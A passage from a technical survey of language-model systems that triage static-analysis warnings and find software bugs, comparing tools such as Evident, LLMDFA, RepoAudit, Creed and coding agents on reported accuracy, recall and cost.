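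Du and colleagues also report that a model's explanation cuts the time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three, and that explanations help even when they contain mistakes. However, they do not describe a controlled test of these times, and the people who worked faster may also have agreed with the model too easily.

#### How far the results carry over

Du led both this study and the development of LLM4PFA, so LLM4PFA's success here is not fully independent evidence. The sample may also be easier than the normal stream of warnings, because the researchers left out cases with missing code and cases that reviewers could not settle. They acknowledge that the results are good partly because BkCheck mostly reports problems that involve short pieces of code.

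The models had more trouble with complicated functions. When every method failed on a warning, the function containing it had, on average, 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than usual. Results were best for division by zero, which follows simple patterns, and worst for null pointers, where a false positive often depends on several conditions at once. In *CoRe*, models also had more difficulty with functions that contained many conditions.

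### Leaving the verdict to an analyser

Evident, the system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, comes from some of the same researchers as LLift and BugLens, but it doesn't leave the final decision to the model. To show why, the paper describes a real sound-driver bug that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. The driver rejects a number if it is greater than 16, then uses it as a limit when writing to an array of 16 elements. A negative number passes this seemingly sufficient check because the value is a signed 64-bit integer. The driver then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which drops the upper half and can leave a positive number above 16. The vendor has since fixed the bug.

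In Evident, the model writes only the harness, the small C program that Frama-C/Eva then examines. The model can still affect the result. If it based the harness on the check in the sound driver and supplied only numbers from 0 to 16, Eva would correctly prove the harness safe but miss the bug.

Evident therefore requires the harness to allow every value that a number's type permits, and it uses Eva to check that no later line narrows the range before the driver code begins. It also checks that Eva reaches the operation named in the warning. In one failed harness, the model had given a data structure the wrong layout. Eva hit an invalid memory access and stopped early, so the lack of an error at the reported line did not show that the warning was false. Finally, Evident looks for places where the harness skips part of the reported route but still reaches the end. If a harness fails any of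 these checks, the model can try to repair it, and Evident keeps the warning if the repairs fail.

The June 2026 version of the paper gave results for 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real. Evident classified 151 correctly by dismissing 111 of the 160 false positives and none of the real bugs. A revised evaluation from October 2026 gives slightly lower figures, with 142 correct and 102 false positives dismissed, and again no real bugs lost. It also compares Evident with BugLens and with the coding agent Codex, all using GPT-5.5:

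| System | False positives dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

Evident has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it is the only one that dismisses no real bugs. Dismissing all 200 warnings would give an accuracy of 80%, higher than any of the four achieves.

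BugLens did much worse here than in its own evaluation, where it lost no bugs. The newer test counts a warning as a real bug whenever the reported error can occur, so the researchers turned off the BugLens stage that judges whether an error would matter. Even so, BugLens dismissed real bugs with all four models they tried, from four bugs with GPT-5.4 mini to 17 with GLM-5.1. Its perfect recall in the earlier test evidently did not carry over to different warnings, models and definitions of a bug.

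Other experiments with GPT-5.5 support restricting the model. When the model could choose the input values and there was no validation, Evident dismissed 116 false positives but also nine real bugs. Requiring the full range of values reduced the number of real bugs dismissed to one, and adding validation reduced it to zero. The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the finished harness and Eva's results and let it make the final decision. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about integers in C, and it removed slightly fewer false positives than Eva alone.

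The drawback is a longer list of warnings to read. Evident left 98 of the 200 warnings for a person to review, and 58 of those were false. In 22 of the 58, the code contained the necessary safety checks, but Eva was not precise enough to prove that they worked. In 21, the harness used a simplified model of a function that omitted a restriction the real function imposes. Each warning cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes, nearly all of it spent running Eva, although Evident can process many warnings in parallel.

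Evident lost none of the 40 bugs, but even if they were a random sample, its true loss rate could still be about 7%. The bugs were also not very varied, since 39 of them came from two groups of drivers. The researchers developed the validation checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. They acknowledge that a harness could pass every check and still leave out the execution that triggers a bug.

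### Asking for several verdicts

A cheaper precaution is to run the model several times and compare its answers. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. One checks whether the verdicts agree. The other gives the model the reasoning from each run and asks it to weigh the arguments and choose a verdict. Unlike in a majority vote, a single run that noticed a condition the others missed could change the final verdict.

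They used three mid-sized reasoning models, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on three sets of test programs. With these precautions, the models kept at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false warnings on every set. The agreement check was enough on two sets, the artificial Juliet programs and the SV-COMP programs from a software-verification competition. For FormAI, a collection of C programs written by a language model, they used both methods.

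These recall figures are well above those from Tencent, but the test programs are probably much simpler than a large company's code. Some of the Juliet results may also reflect memorisation. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from Juliet programs and found that o4-mini could often still identify them. They therefore rely mainly on FormAI, because they had judged its warnings themselves and had not published the answers.

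As with AdaTaint's voting, comparing runs cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. BugLens also used majority voting and still dismissed real bugs in the Evident comparison. Klieber and colleagues also had the model write programs to trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program written for a false warning, so a valid program was strong evidence of a real bug. The lack of a valid program is not strong evidence that a warning is false, because the model may fail to find the input that triggers a real flaw.

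### Bugs the analyser never reported

All these recall figures count only the real bugs among the analyser's warnings. Tencent's 105 bugs are those that BkCheck reported and reviewers confirmed, and nobody knows how many others the code contains. Triage cannot find a bug that the analyser did not report. Even the four bugs that BugLens found after human reviewers had missed them were among Suture's warnings.

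The share of bugs that reaches developers is therefore the product of the shares that the two stages keep. If an analyser reports 60% of the bugs in a program and the filter keeps 75% of those, developers see 45% of the bugs. In the IRIS evaluation, CodeQL alone found 27 of 120 known vulnerabilities. Even a perfect filter would have left the other 93 undetected. A filter with a recall of 75% would have reduced the 27 to about 20. IRIS avoids some of these losses because its model adds missing sources and sinks before CodeQL runs.

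## Models that trace data flow themselves

IRIS relies on CodeQL to follow the data, but some systems have the model do it instead. Because the model reads the source text directly, the code doesn't have to compile. Infer needs a successful build, so it can't examine a half-written program or an old project whose build tools no longer work. Adapting a model-based system to another programming language also takes little more than a new parser.

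Models that trace data flow themselves make more mistakes as functions and the paths they follow get longer. LLMDFA and RepoAudit, two related systems from Purdue University, therefore ask the model one small question at a time and combine the answers with ordinary code.

### LLMDFA step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMDFA*, illustrate their method with a Java program, simplified here:

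```java
1   int foo(int a, int b) {
2       if (Math.abs(b) > 1)
3           print(a / b);
4       return b;
5   }
6   void main(String[] args) {
7       int x = Integer.parseInt(args[0]);
8       int y = x * x + 1;
9       int z = x;
10      y = foo(y, z);
11      print(x / y);
12  }
```

The user chooses `x`, which may be zero, and dividing by zero crashes the program. The source is therefore `x` on line 7, and the sinks are the divisors on lines 3 and 11.

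LLMDFA first has to find these sources and sinks. It has a model write a short script that searches the syntax tree, for example for the second operand of every division, because asking the model about every line would be expensive. LLMDFA tests the script on example programs with known sources and sinks and returns any mistakes to the model until the script gets every example right. The finished script works on any program, so the model has to write it only once for each kind of bug.

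LLMDFA next summarises the data flow within each function. It pairs every value that could start a flow (a source, a parameter or the result of a call) with every place where one could end (a sink, an argument to a call or a return value). For each pair, the model answers yes or no and explains its answer. For division by zero, the question is whether the two values are equal, because `x * x + 1` depends on `x` but is not zero when `x` is. In the example, the model should find that `x` reaches the second argument of `foo`, that `b` reaches both the division on line 3 and the return value, and that the result of `foo` reaches the divisor on line 11.

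Ordinary code then joins the summaries wherever one function calls another. This produces two complete routes from `x` to a divisor. One ends inside `foo` on line 3, and the other passes through `foo` and ends on line 11.

Finally, LLMDFA tests whether each route is feasible. A parser collects the conditions along the route, and the model translates them into a script for Z3, a constraint solver, which checks whether they can all be true at once. The bug on line 3 would require `b` to be zero and its absolute value to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so LLMDFA drops that route. It correctly reports the route to line 11, which has no such conflict. If the script still doesn't run after three repairs, the model decides without Z3 whether the route is feasible.

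The solver can only be as accurate as the model's translation. In samples that the researchers checked, GPT-3.5 encoded the conditions correctly in 76% to 89% of its scripts, depending on the kind of bug. One faulty script translated `Math.abs(b) > 1` as "`b` is greater than 1 and less than −1", where the "and" should have been "or". No number satisfies that condition, so LLMDFA correctly rejected the route for a `b` of zero but would have wrongly rejected a route on which `b` was 5.

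Other mistakes can hide real bugs. If a condition depends on a global variable, LLMDFA uses only the variable's initial value, even if the program changes it later. Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that such conditions can always be true, which would cause more false positives but fewer missed bugs.

### What LLMDFA found

Wang and colleagues first tested LLMDFA on the artificial Juliet programs, after removing comments and disguising names that might reveal the answers. They looked for division by zero, cross-site scripting (where untrusted text runs as code in a visitor's browser) and command injection (where it becomes part of an operating-system command). In this table, each cell gives precision and then recall:

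| System | Division by zero | Cross-site scripting | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDFA, GPT-3.5 | 74% / 92% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 78% |
| LLMDFA, GPT-4 | 81% / 96% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 89% |
| CodeFuseQuery | 29% / 81% | 92% / 80% | 87% / 54% |
| Pinpoint | 94% / 63% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 31% |

CodeFuseQuery and Pinpoint are conventional analysers. Pinpoint had the best precision on division by zero but found far fewer bugs than LLMDFA, partly because it lacked suitable sources and sinks. Labelling these better might therefore have closed some of the gap without replacing the analyser. LLMDFA's perfect precision on the other two kinds of bug is little evidence of how well its feasibility check works, because the test programs for those bugs contain no paths that look like bugs but can never be executed.

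A harder test used TaintBench, a collection of 39 real Android malware apps with 1.4 million lines of code. The apps depend on an outdated build tool, so the researchers could not compile them. On a sample of 80 known data-flow routes, LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 found 49 and made 16 false reports. CodeFuseQuery, which does not need compiled code, found 35 and made 13 false reports. When asked for the bugs directly, GPT-3.5 found only 20 and made 26 false reports.

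LLMDFA also found 99 of 138 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, with eight false reports. Adapting it from Java required changes to no more than 100 lines of code.

*NESA* (2024) describes a more general version of this approach. The user writes an analysis policy in a restricted form of Datalog, a logic-based query language, and the policy divides the analysis into small questions for the model. On a TaintBench task, NESA had 66% precision and 79% recall.

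LLMDFA cost between $0.04 and $0.14 per detection on the Juliet programs, but those programs are small. The number of questions grows with the number of value pairs in each function, including pairs unrelated to any bug. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LLMDFA suits selected modules better than whole programs.

### Following only the relevant functions

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions by examining a function only when a suspicious value reaches it. In one example, from the networking library sofa-pbrpc, the function `field2json` sets a pointer to null and gives it a proper value only if a data field has the "repeated" type. Otherwise, it returns the null pointer to its caller, `parse_msg`, which uses it without checking whether it is null.

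RepoAudit first uses simple patterns to find starting points, in this case a pointer set to null. It then gives the model the function `field2json` and prompts it to trace the null value along each feasible path. The prompt instructs the model to identify which pointers refer to the same memory, pick out the statements that affect the value, and list the paths. On one path, the null value reaches the return statement, so RepoAudit uses the call graph to find the callers and prompts the model to analyze `parse_msg` next. On the other two paths, the value goes no further and RepoAudit stops. The project's data-dependence graph has about 360,000 edges, but this bug involves only two functions.

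RepoAudit stores each answer by function and starting value, and reuses it when another path reaches the same point. Without this memory, audits cost three to four times as much on average. An audit of part of ICU, a text-processing library, took about three hours with the memory and had not finished after 72 hours without it. *FlowArk* (2026) extends this idea across agents that analyse the same Android app, so later agents can reuse earlier agents' findings.

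RepoAudit then validates the results in two ways. A parser rejects any claimed flow that contradicts the order in which statements run. For each candidate bug, the model also checks the whole route for contradictory conditions in different functions. LLMDFA normally uses a solver for this second check. When Guo and colleagues removed both checks from RepoAudit, false reports rose from 11 to 38, while the number of real bugs found stayed at 40.

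### What RepoAudit found

Guo and colleagues tested RepoAudit on 15 projects or parts of projects, averaging 251,000 lines of code. They looked for null-pointer errors, memory leaks and uses of memory after the program had freed it.

| Model | Real bugs | Precision | Average cost per project | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 78% | $2.54 | 26 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 88% | $0.57 | 76 minutes |
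| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 87% | $1.59 | 20 minutes |
| o3-mini | 42 | 82% | $0.30 | 10 minutes |

With every model, RepoAudit found all 21 bugs that earlier papers had reported in these projects. The other bugs it found were new. Infer found seven bugs and made two false reports, but it could analyse only eight of the 15 projects because two did not build and it crashed on the other five.

Finding all 21 known bugs is weak evidence that RepoAudit has high recall in general. In an independent test reported in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found only two of 110 known bugs. RepoAudit also follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss bugs in which the value passes through more.

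In a separate search of nine projects, RepoAudit found 185 new bugs and made 31 false reports. Developers confirmed 95 of the bugs and fixed another 79. However, 155 of the 185 came from two projects, including 86 null-pointer errors in the library libuv and 67 leaks in the caching program memcached.

Guo and colleagues also compared how many prompts RepoAudit and LLMDFA need. LLMDFA needed 165 times as many on average, even when they limited it to the functions on known buggy paths.

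### How one wrong summary spreads

The function `load_config` from the start of this report reads its settings through `read_file`. Suppose that `read_file` looks like this:

```c
int read_file(const char *path, char *out, int size) {
    FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
    if (f == NULL)
        return -1;
    int n = (int)fread(out, 1, size, f);
    fclose(f);
    return n;
}
```

To look for leaks, a system like RepoAudit starts where `load_config` allocates `buf` and follows the pointer into `read_file`, where its name is `out`. The correct summary is that `read_file` writes to the buffer but never frees it. But a model might see `fclose(f)`, which only closes the file, and conclude that the function also releases the buffer. The verdict on `load_config` depends on which summary the model gives:

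| Summary of `read_file` | Early return on line 6 | Lines 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Never frees the buffer (correct) | Leak reported | No warning |
| Frees the buffer if reading fails | Leak missed | No warning |
| Always frees the buffer | Leak missed | Two false warnings, because the program appears to use freed memory and then free it again |

With either wrong summary, the model could analyse every line of `load_config` correctly and still miss the leak. Validation would not catch it, because validation only examines candidate bugs and the leak never becomes one. If 30 other functions pass a buffer to `read_file`, the system may also reuse the wrong summary from memory for all of them.

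Mistakes also accumulate along a route. If each summary independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four summaries on a four-summary route are right is about 81% (0.95⁴).

Both systems made mistakes like these in real code. In one TaintBench app, data about the user's text messages passes through a function called `processResults` on its way to a remote server. The function contains a loop and an exception handler, and GPT-3.5 did not detect the flow through it, so LLMDFA missed the whole route. In another app, a long function handles each command in a separate branch. GPT-3.5 wrongly connected a web address in one branch to a message in another, so LLMDFA reported a route that cannot exist.

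RepoAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a leak in the style-sheet library libsass that closely resembles the one in `load_config`. One function allocates an object and passes it to another, which returns early without freeing the object if a second allocation fails. Claude missed the early return, but DeepSeek R1 detected it and found the leak.

### Bugs between programming languages

Models can also follow data from one programming language into another, where many conventional analysers stop. PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, has a Python interface, but much of the computation happens in C++ and in CUDA code for graphics processors. These layers exchange tensors, which are arrays of numbers stored with details such as their shape and memory layout. One layer may rely on a check that another never makes. For example, PyTorch's `EmbeddingBag` operation should accept only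 one- or two-dimensional input, but in one bug the C++ code did not enforce this.

*Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) presents Phoenix, a system that uses GPT-5.4 to look for such bugs. It starts from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 CWE categories. For each one, the model describes the bug pattern and names a function or other identifier to search for. Phoenix retrieves the matching code, and the model records how information about a tensor passes from one piece of code to another and which conditions should hold. The model then checks whether the code meets those conditions. Phoenix therefore examines selected transfers of information rather than every route through PyTorch.

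Phoenix gave 36 warnings, and the researchers judged 31 of them to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 fixes from the researchers. One bug was in code that calculates where each sample's data begins in memory. The code left out the depth of three-dimensional data, so PyTorch could silently use the wrong numbers. Another was a missing pair of parentheses in the calculation of a limit on communication channels. The code should have divided the available memory by four times the number of processes, but it divided by four and then multiplied by the number of processes. With eight processes, the limit would be 64 times too high.

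Retrieving real code was important, since only 17 of Phoenix's 43 warnings were real when the model had to describe the transfers without it. The conventional analysers Bandit and the Clang Static Analyzer gave 390 warnings on PyTorch and found one real bug between them, but neither checks for broken assumptions about tensors.

Nobody knows how many such bugs PyTorch contains, so Phoenix's recall is unknown. Phoenix found 31 bugs, and two fuzzers that use a language model to generate PyTorch programs found 20 between them. Only one bug appears in both sets.

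### The missing guarantee

A conventional analysis can sometimes prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. For taint analysis, Kishor and colleagues define a function summary as sound if it includes every flow that could occur in the function and in everything it calls, whatever the calling code does. If all the summaries are sound and the program meets the analysis's assumptions, combining them cannot miss a flow. When the analysis cannot determine which flows occur, it can over-approximate by assuming that every input reaches every output.

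When a model answers that no data flows between two points, it may have overlooked a flow. It can also invent flows, so its summaries are neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. A high benchmark score shows that such mistakes are uncommon on the test programs but does not identify which summaries of a new program are wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that RepoAudit is "not sound" because of its four-function limit. It would still be unsound without the limit, because each summary would depend on the model's judgement.

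Instructing a model to follow a sound method does not prevent errors either. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) prompted models to perform abstract interpretation, a standard theory of sound approximation, on 22 programs from a software-verification competition. The models could reason in that style but made logical errors, especially on structurally complex programs.

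This lack of soundness matters less to a team that just wants to find more bugs, since many conventional bug finders are not sound either. It is a much bigger problem for someone who needs evidence that no route exists, for example that passwords can never reach a log file.

### Attempts to restore a guarantee

Kishor and colleagues built a system in which a model proposes taint summaries and conventional analysis checks them, which restores a guarantee within stated assumptions. When simple checks cannot prove a summary, the checker looks at the functions that the summarised function calls. It works out the largest set of flows each of them could have without making the summary wrong, then tries to prove that they have no others. Allowing as many flows as possible leaves less to prove, so the checker can often avoid analysing complicated code in detail. Checking took less than two and a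 half minutes for each of the six codebases.

The 93% success rate mostly reflects easy cases. The model summarized 2,535 methods, and for more than 2,000 of them its summary was that every input reaches every output, which is sound by definition. The checker could not prove the summaries for 118 methods, all in one codebase, though some of those summaries may still be correct.

The guarantee is also limited to code that compiles, because the checker needs information from the compiler. Analyzing code that does not compile was one of the main reasons for using a model. The proofs apply to one version of one application, so developers have to repeat the check after every change.

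Evident, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, does something similar for one warning at a time.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes NLForge, which imitates the structure of a formal program proof. For each function, the model writes in plain language what callers must ensure, such as that a pointer is not null. It then checks the function's code assuming callers do so, and works out which of those requirements the function actually needs. Unlike in a formal proof, the model does the checking, so a mistake in its reasoning can still hide a bug.

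A model can also write part of a sound analyser, as in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025). The model writes code that over-approximates the effect of individual operations, and the aim is to accept only code that passes a soundness check. The analyser can then reuse accepted code without relying on the model's judgement. So far, the researchers have studied this for verifying neural networks, not for finding bugs in ordinary software.

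## Coding agents that read a repository without an analyser

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex chooses which function to read next, whereas LLMDFA and RepoAudit use ordinary code to make that choice. The agent uses tools to list files, search their text, open them and run commands until it is ready to write a report.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2 September 2025) was an early test of such agents on real software. The company, which makes the analyser of the same name, ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications totalling more than 800,000 lines of code. Its researchers reviewed all 445 reports by hand and tested most of them on the running application. Of Claude Code's 330 reports, 46 (14%) were real vulnerabilities, as were 21 (18%) of Codex's 115.

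### From a suspicion to a report

Semgrep asked for one kind of flaw at a time, such as the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user can open someone else's record by changing the number in a request. Suppose an agent is looking for an IDOR in an invoicing application. It lists the project's files and opens the one that maps web addresses to functions. It then searches for functions that look up a record by number and finds `show_invoice`, which fetches an invoice without checking that the logged-in user owns it. Another file may make that check before `show_invoice` runs, so the agent opens the code that handles every incoming request. If it finds no check there either, it reports the flaw, quotes the relevant lines and perhaps suggests a fix.

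The agent can easily stop searching too soon. If the check is in a file it never opens, its report is a false positive. If it searches for the wrong word, it may never find `show_invoice`.

Some agents also run the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with a model from early 2026. The prompt essentially asked the agent to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the project to check suspected bugs, and then either submitted a bug report or said it had found nothing.

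In Semgrep's test, the results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Each cell gives the number of real vulnerabilities out of the number of reports:

| Kind of flaw | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection (input changes a database query) | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
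| Server-side request forgery (input chooses where the server sends a request) | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |

Semgrep attributes the agents' poor results on SQL injection and cross-site scripting to difficulty following data between functions and from the server to the browser. The agents also overlooked sanitisers, as models did in the taint tests by Ma and colleagues. Claude Code's better results on IDORs came mostly from one application, where it made ten of its 13 correct reports and no mistakes. In the other ten applications combined, only three of its 49 IDOR reports were real.

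The prompt may have encouraged false positives. Whether or not an application had any vulnerabilities of the given kind, the prompt told the agent that someone had reported several and asked it to find them all. Some of the wrong reports were harmless, such as advice to protect a database query that was already safe, but others came with fixes that would have broken working code. Semgrep could not measure recall, as is usual with real software.

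Semgrep has since run its IDOR test on newer models. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM 5.2 had an F1 of 39% and Claude Code 32%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna led in Semgrep's later article, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. These F1 scores are not comparable with the 14% and 18% from 2025, which measure only precision.

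### Files the agent never opens

A conventional analyser examines every file it supports, but an agent chooses which files to read, and its choice changes from run to run. Semgrep ran its IDOR prompt three times on each of three applications. On one, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 reports, which only partly overlapped. On another, only the first run reported a missing permission check in the search function.

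Semgrep thinks the main cause is the limited amount of text that a model can use well, though it did not test this. When a session gets long, the agent condenses its earlier work into a summary, which can lose details such as function names. Whatever the cause, the variation is a practical problem because bug-tracking software often treats a missing warning as a sign that someone fixed the code.

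The breadth of the request seems to matter too. Anthropic designed Claude Code's built-in `/security-review` command to check a single proposed change. When Semgrep ran it on three entire applications, it found one cross-site scripting flaw and nothing else. Prompts that asked for one kind of flaw had found many more.

One remedy is to have a program, rather than the agent, choose which files to examine. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Frontier models found the flaw on only some runs, while a smaller local model found it every time because a simple program made it go through the repository file by file. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes a similar method that the database company Materialize uses on its own code, in which a short script picks each unit to examine, such as a proposed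 change, and starts a fresh Claude session for it.

Models often miss a bug even when they are given the right file. *Will It Mythos?*, a May 2026 test on the blog I've done some things, tried models on nine bugs that Claude Mythos had found, giving them the file containing each bug but no hint about what was wrong. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine. The hardest bugs depended on code in other files, which the models were free to open. Running a model inside a full coding agent instead of with a basic set of tools never improved its score and always cost more. But most models had only one attempt per bug, so small differences between their scores mean little.

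### Twenty-one past logic bugs

An agent can look for typical signs of each of Semgrep's six familiar kinds of flaw, but a logic bug may have no such signs. The program breaks an invariant, a rule about what it should do, and often doesn't crash. For example, a compression library should always be able to restore the original file, but it can restore a slightly different one without reporting an error.

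Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. In agentic code review, the agent reads the code and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code is right, and a step it cannot justify may indicate a bug. In the other two methods, the model helps a fuzzer or directs symbolic execution, the path-following technique behind the Clang Static Analyzer.

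The test set contained 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from another, Brotli. The model received the source code from before the fix. In "blind" trials it had to work out the invariant for itself, and in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

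| Method | Bugs found, blind (of 21) | Bugs found, informed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The researchers ran the model's proposed inputs on the program before and after the fix, and counted the bug as found if any input produced a different output or return value in the two versions. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each, but it received no information about its score until the run ended.

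This scoring method does not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation, but it gives a lucky guess the same credit as correct reasoning. Lucky guesses were probably rare, since fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials. The score also measures only recall, so a run could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still get full marks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made a related complaint that Anthropic had published the earlier Mythos Preview's successes, but not how often the model wrongly flagged code as vulnerable.

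The large gap between the blind and informed trials suggests that Mythos 5 had more trouble working out the rule than finding where the code broke it. However, the researchers supplied the exact invariant that each bug violated, which is a strong hint. A developer who listed everything a library should do would have a long list and not know which item to check. The informed scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a team could expect.

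There were only 21 bugs, 17 of them from two projects, so the difference between 11 and 8 is too small to rank code review above informal proofs. The poor result for fuzzing is clearer but may not apply to other ways of combining a fuzzer with a model. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that CODE-AUGUR, whose fuzzer tries to break an agent's assertions, found 34% to 370% more bugs than rival agent systems on two other test sets.

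Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one bug. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. The improvement is large, but Anthropic developed these models, chose the bugs and ran the test. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the fixes. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code, but this may miss bugs that a model can recognise in the code but not describe from memory.

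The runs also turned up 316 bugs that were not on the list. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, writes that 189 of them were already fixed or known and that Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In separate searches, informal proofs led to more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them, and to several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. One of the compiler bugs, present for more than seven years, let a five-line program read freed memory using only features that are supposed to make this impossible. Code review found new flaws in macOS and in the chip-security project Caliptra.

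### Inferring what the developer assumed

If the hard part is working out the rule, making the model do that as a separate step may help. Creed, the October 2026 system by Liu and Böhme, does this with one prompt per function. The model first lists what the code does, operation by operation and as a whole. For each action, it infers what the developer must have believed, then assesses whether that belief is reasonable and under what conditions it would be false.

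Either question can expose a bug. In the login function described earlier, the developer believed that identical error messages would hide which accounts exist. That is reasonable, but it fails if the response times differ. The content-management system PublicCMS let a user cancel a pending payment after checking only that the payment belonged to the same website as the user. The developer had apparently assumed that belonging to the site was sufficient permission, which was unreasonable because the payment could be someone else's.

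Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 functions with vulnerabilities that became public between September 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with four other methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Method | Vulnerabilities correctly explained (of 50) | Of these, not reported again in the fixed version | Reports to read per vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 33 | 7.9 |
| General prompt, extended thinking | 34 | 26 | 11.3 |
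| General prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial (several agents debate) | 21 | 20 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |

A report counted only if its explanation matched the public description of the vulnerability and the fix. GPT-5.4 made the first comparison, and the researchers rechecked every match by hand. RepoAudit's score is a poor measure of its quality, because it covers the type and language of only two of the 50 bugs.

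Whether Creed finds more vulnerabilities than extended thinking depends on how many reports a person reads. Reading only the first report for each function would find 23 with Creed and 27 with extended thinking. With two reports per function, Creed leads by five, 34 to 29. Its individual steps seem to help. Creed found 30 vulnerabilities without the list of actions, and 33 without either of the two questions about beliefs. Having other agents debate Creed's reports cut the reading to 2.8 reports per vulnerability, but only 18 vulnerabilities remained afterwards.

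Many of the reports that did not match the known vulnerability were still correct. The researchers examined the first report for each of the 50 functions and judged 37 correct, including 14 about vulnerabilities other than the known one. Ten of the 13 wrong reports described a danger that code elsewhere in the program already prevented. An agent that could open other files might have avoided some of these errors.

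Creed's precision of 74% for first reports is much higher than the 14% and 18% in Semgrep's test, but Creed had an easier task. Every function in the test set contained a known vulnerability, while most functions in an ordinary repository contain none. Creed also did not have to find the vulnerable function among thousands of others.

### Small models in a fixed search

In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) focus on choosing which functions to examine, because running a frontier model on everything is expensive. They cite OpenAI's figure of about $1.2 million for a run that found and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, or about $1,280 each. Their system, from November 2026, searches with ordinary programs and a model small enough to run on a gaming PC.

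The search always begins with widely used C and C++ projects that nobody is known to fuzz regularly. One set of programs searches each project's history for incomplete fixes, such as a length check that a developer added before copying data in one function but not before a similar copy in another. A second set looks for risky patterns in the current code, such as a calculation that could overflow just before a memory allocation.

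The model, Intern-Decision-4B, then answers a fixed question about each candidate function by scoring each permitted answer instead of writing text. People and stronger coding agents examine the candidates that rank highest on these scores. A candidate counts as a finding only after someone has reproduced the error.

On its own, the model is poor at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given a vulnerable function and its fixed version, it did so only 56% of the time. The scores also can't be used as probabilities. In one evaluation of such a model, the average score implied a 35% chance of a real bug, when the true rate was 0.5%.

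A model that judges candidate functions poorly can still improve the order in which people read them. De Wachter and colleagues checked, for 75 publicly known vulnerabilities, whether the function that developers later fixed appeared among the top 25 candidates for its repository. It did in 21% of cases, 1.4 times the rate for the same candidates in random order (about 15%). Most of the misses occurred because the earlier programs had not selected the function as a candidate.

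In the actual search, the model's order put 7.5 times as many confirmed findings in the top ten as random order did. The researchers warn that this figure is inflated. They counted only lists that had produced a confirmed finding, and reviewers had read those lists in the model's order, so a bug near the bottom was less likely to be confirmed.

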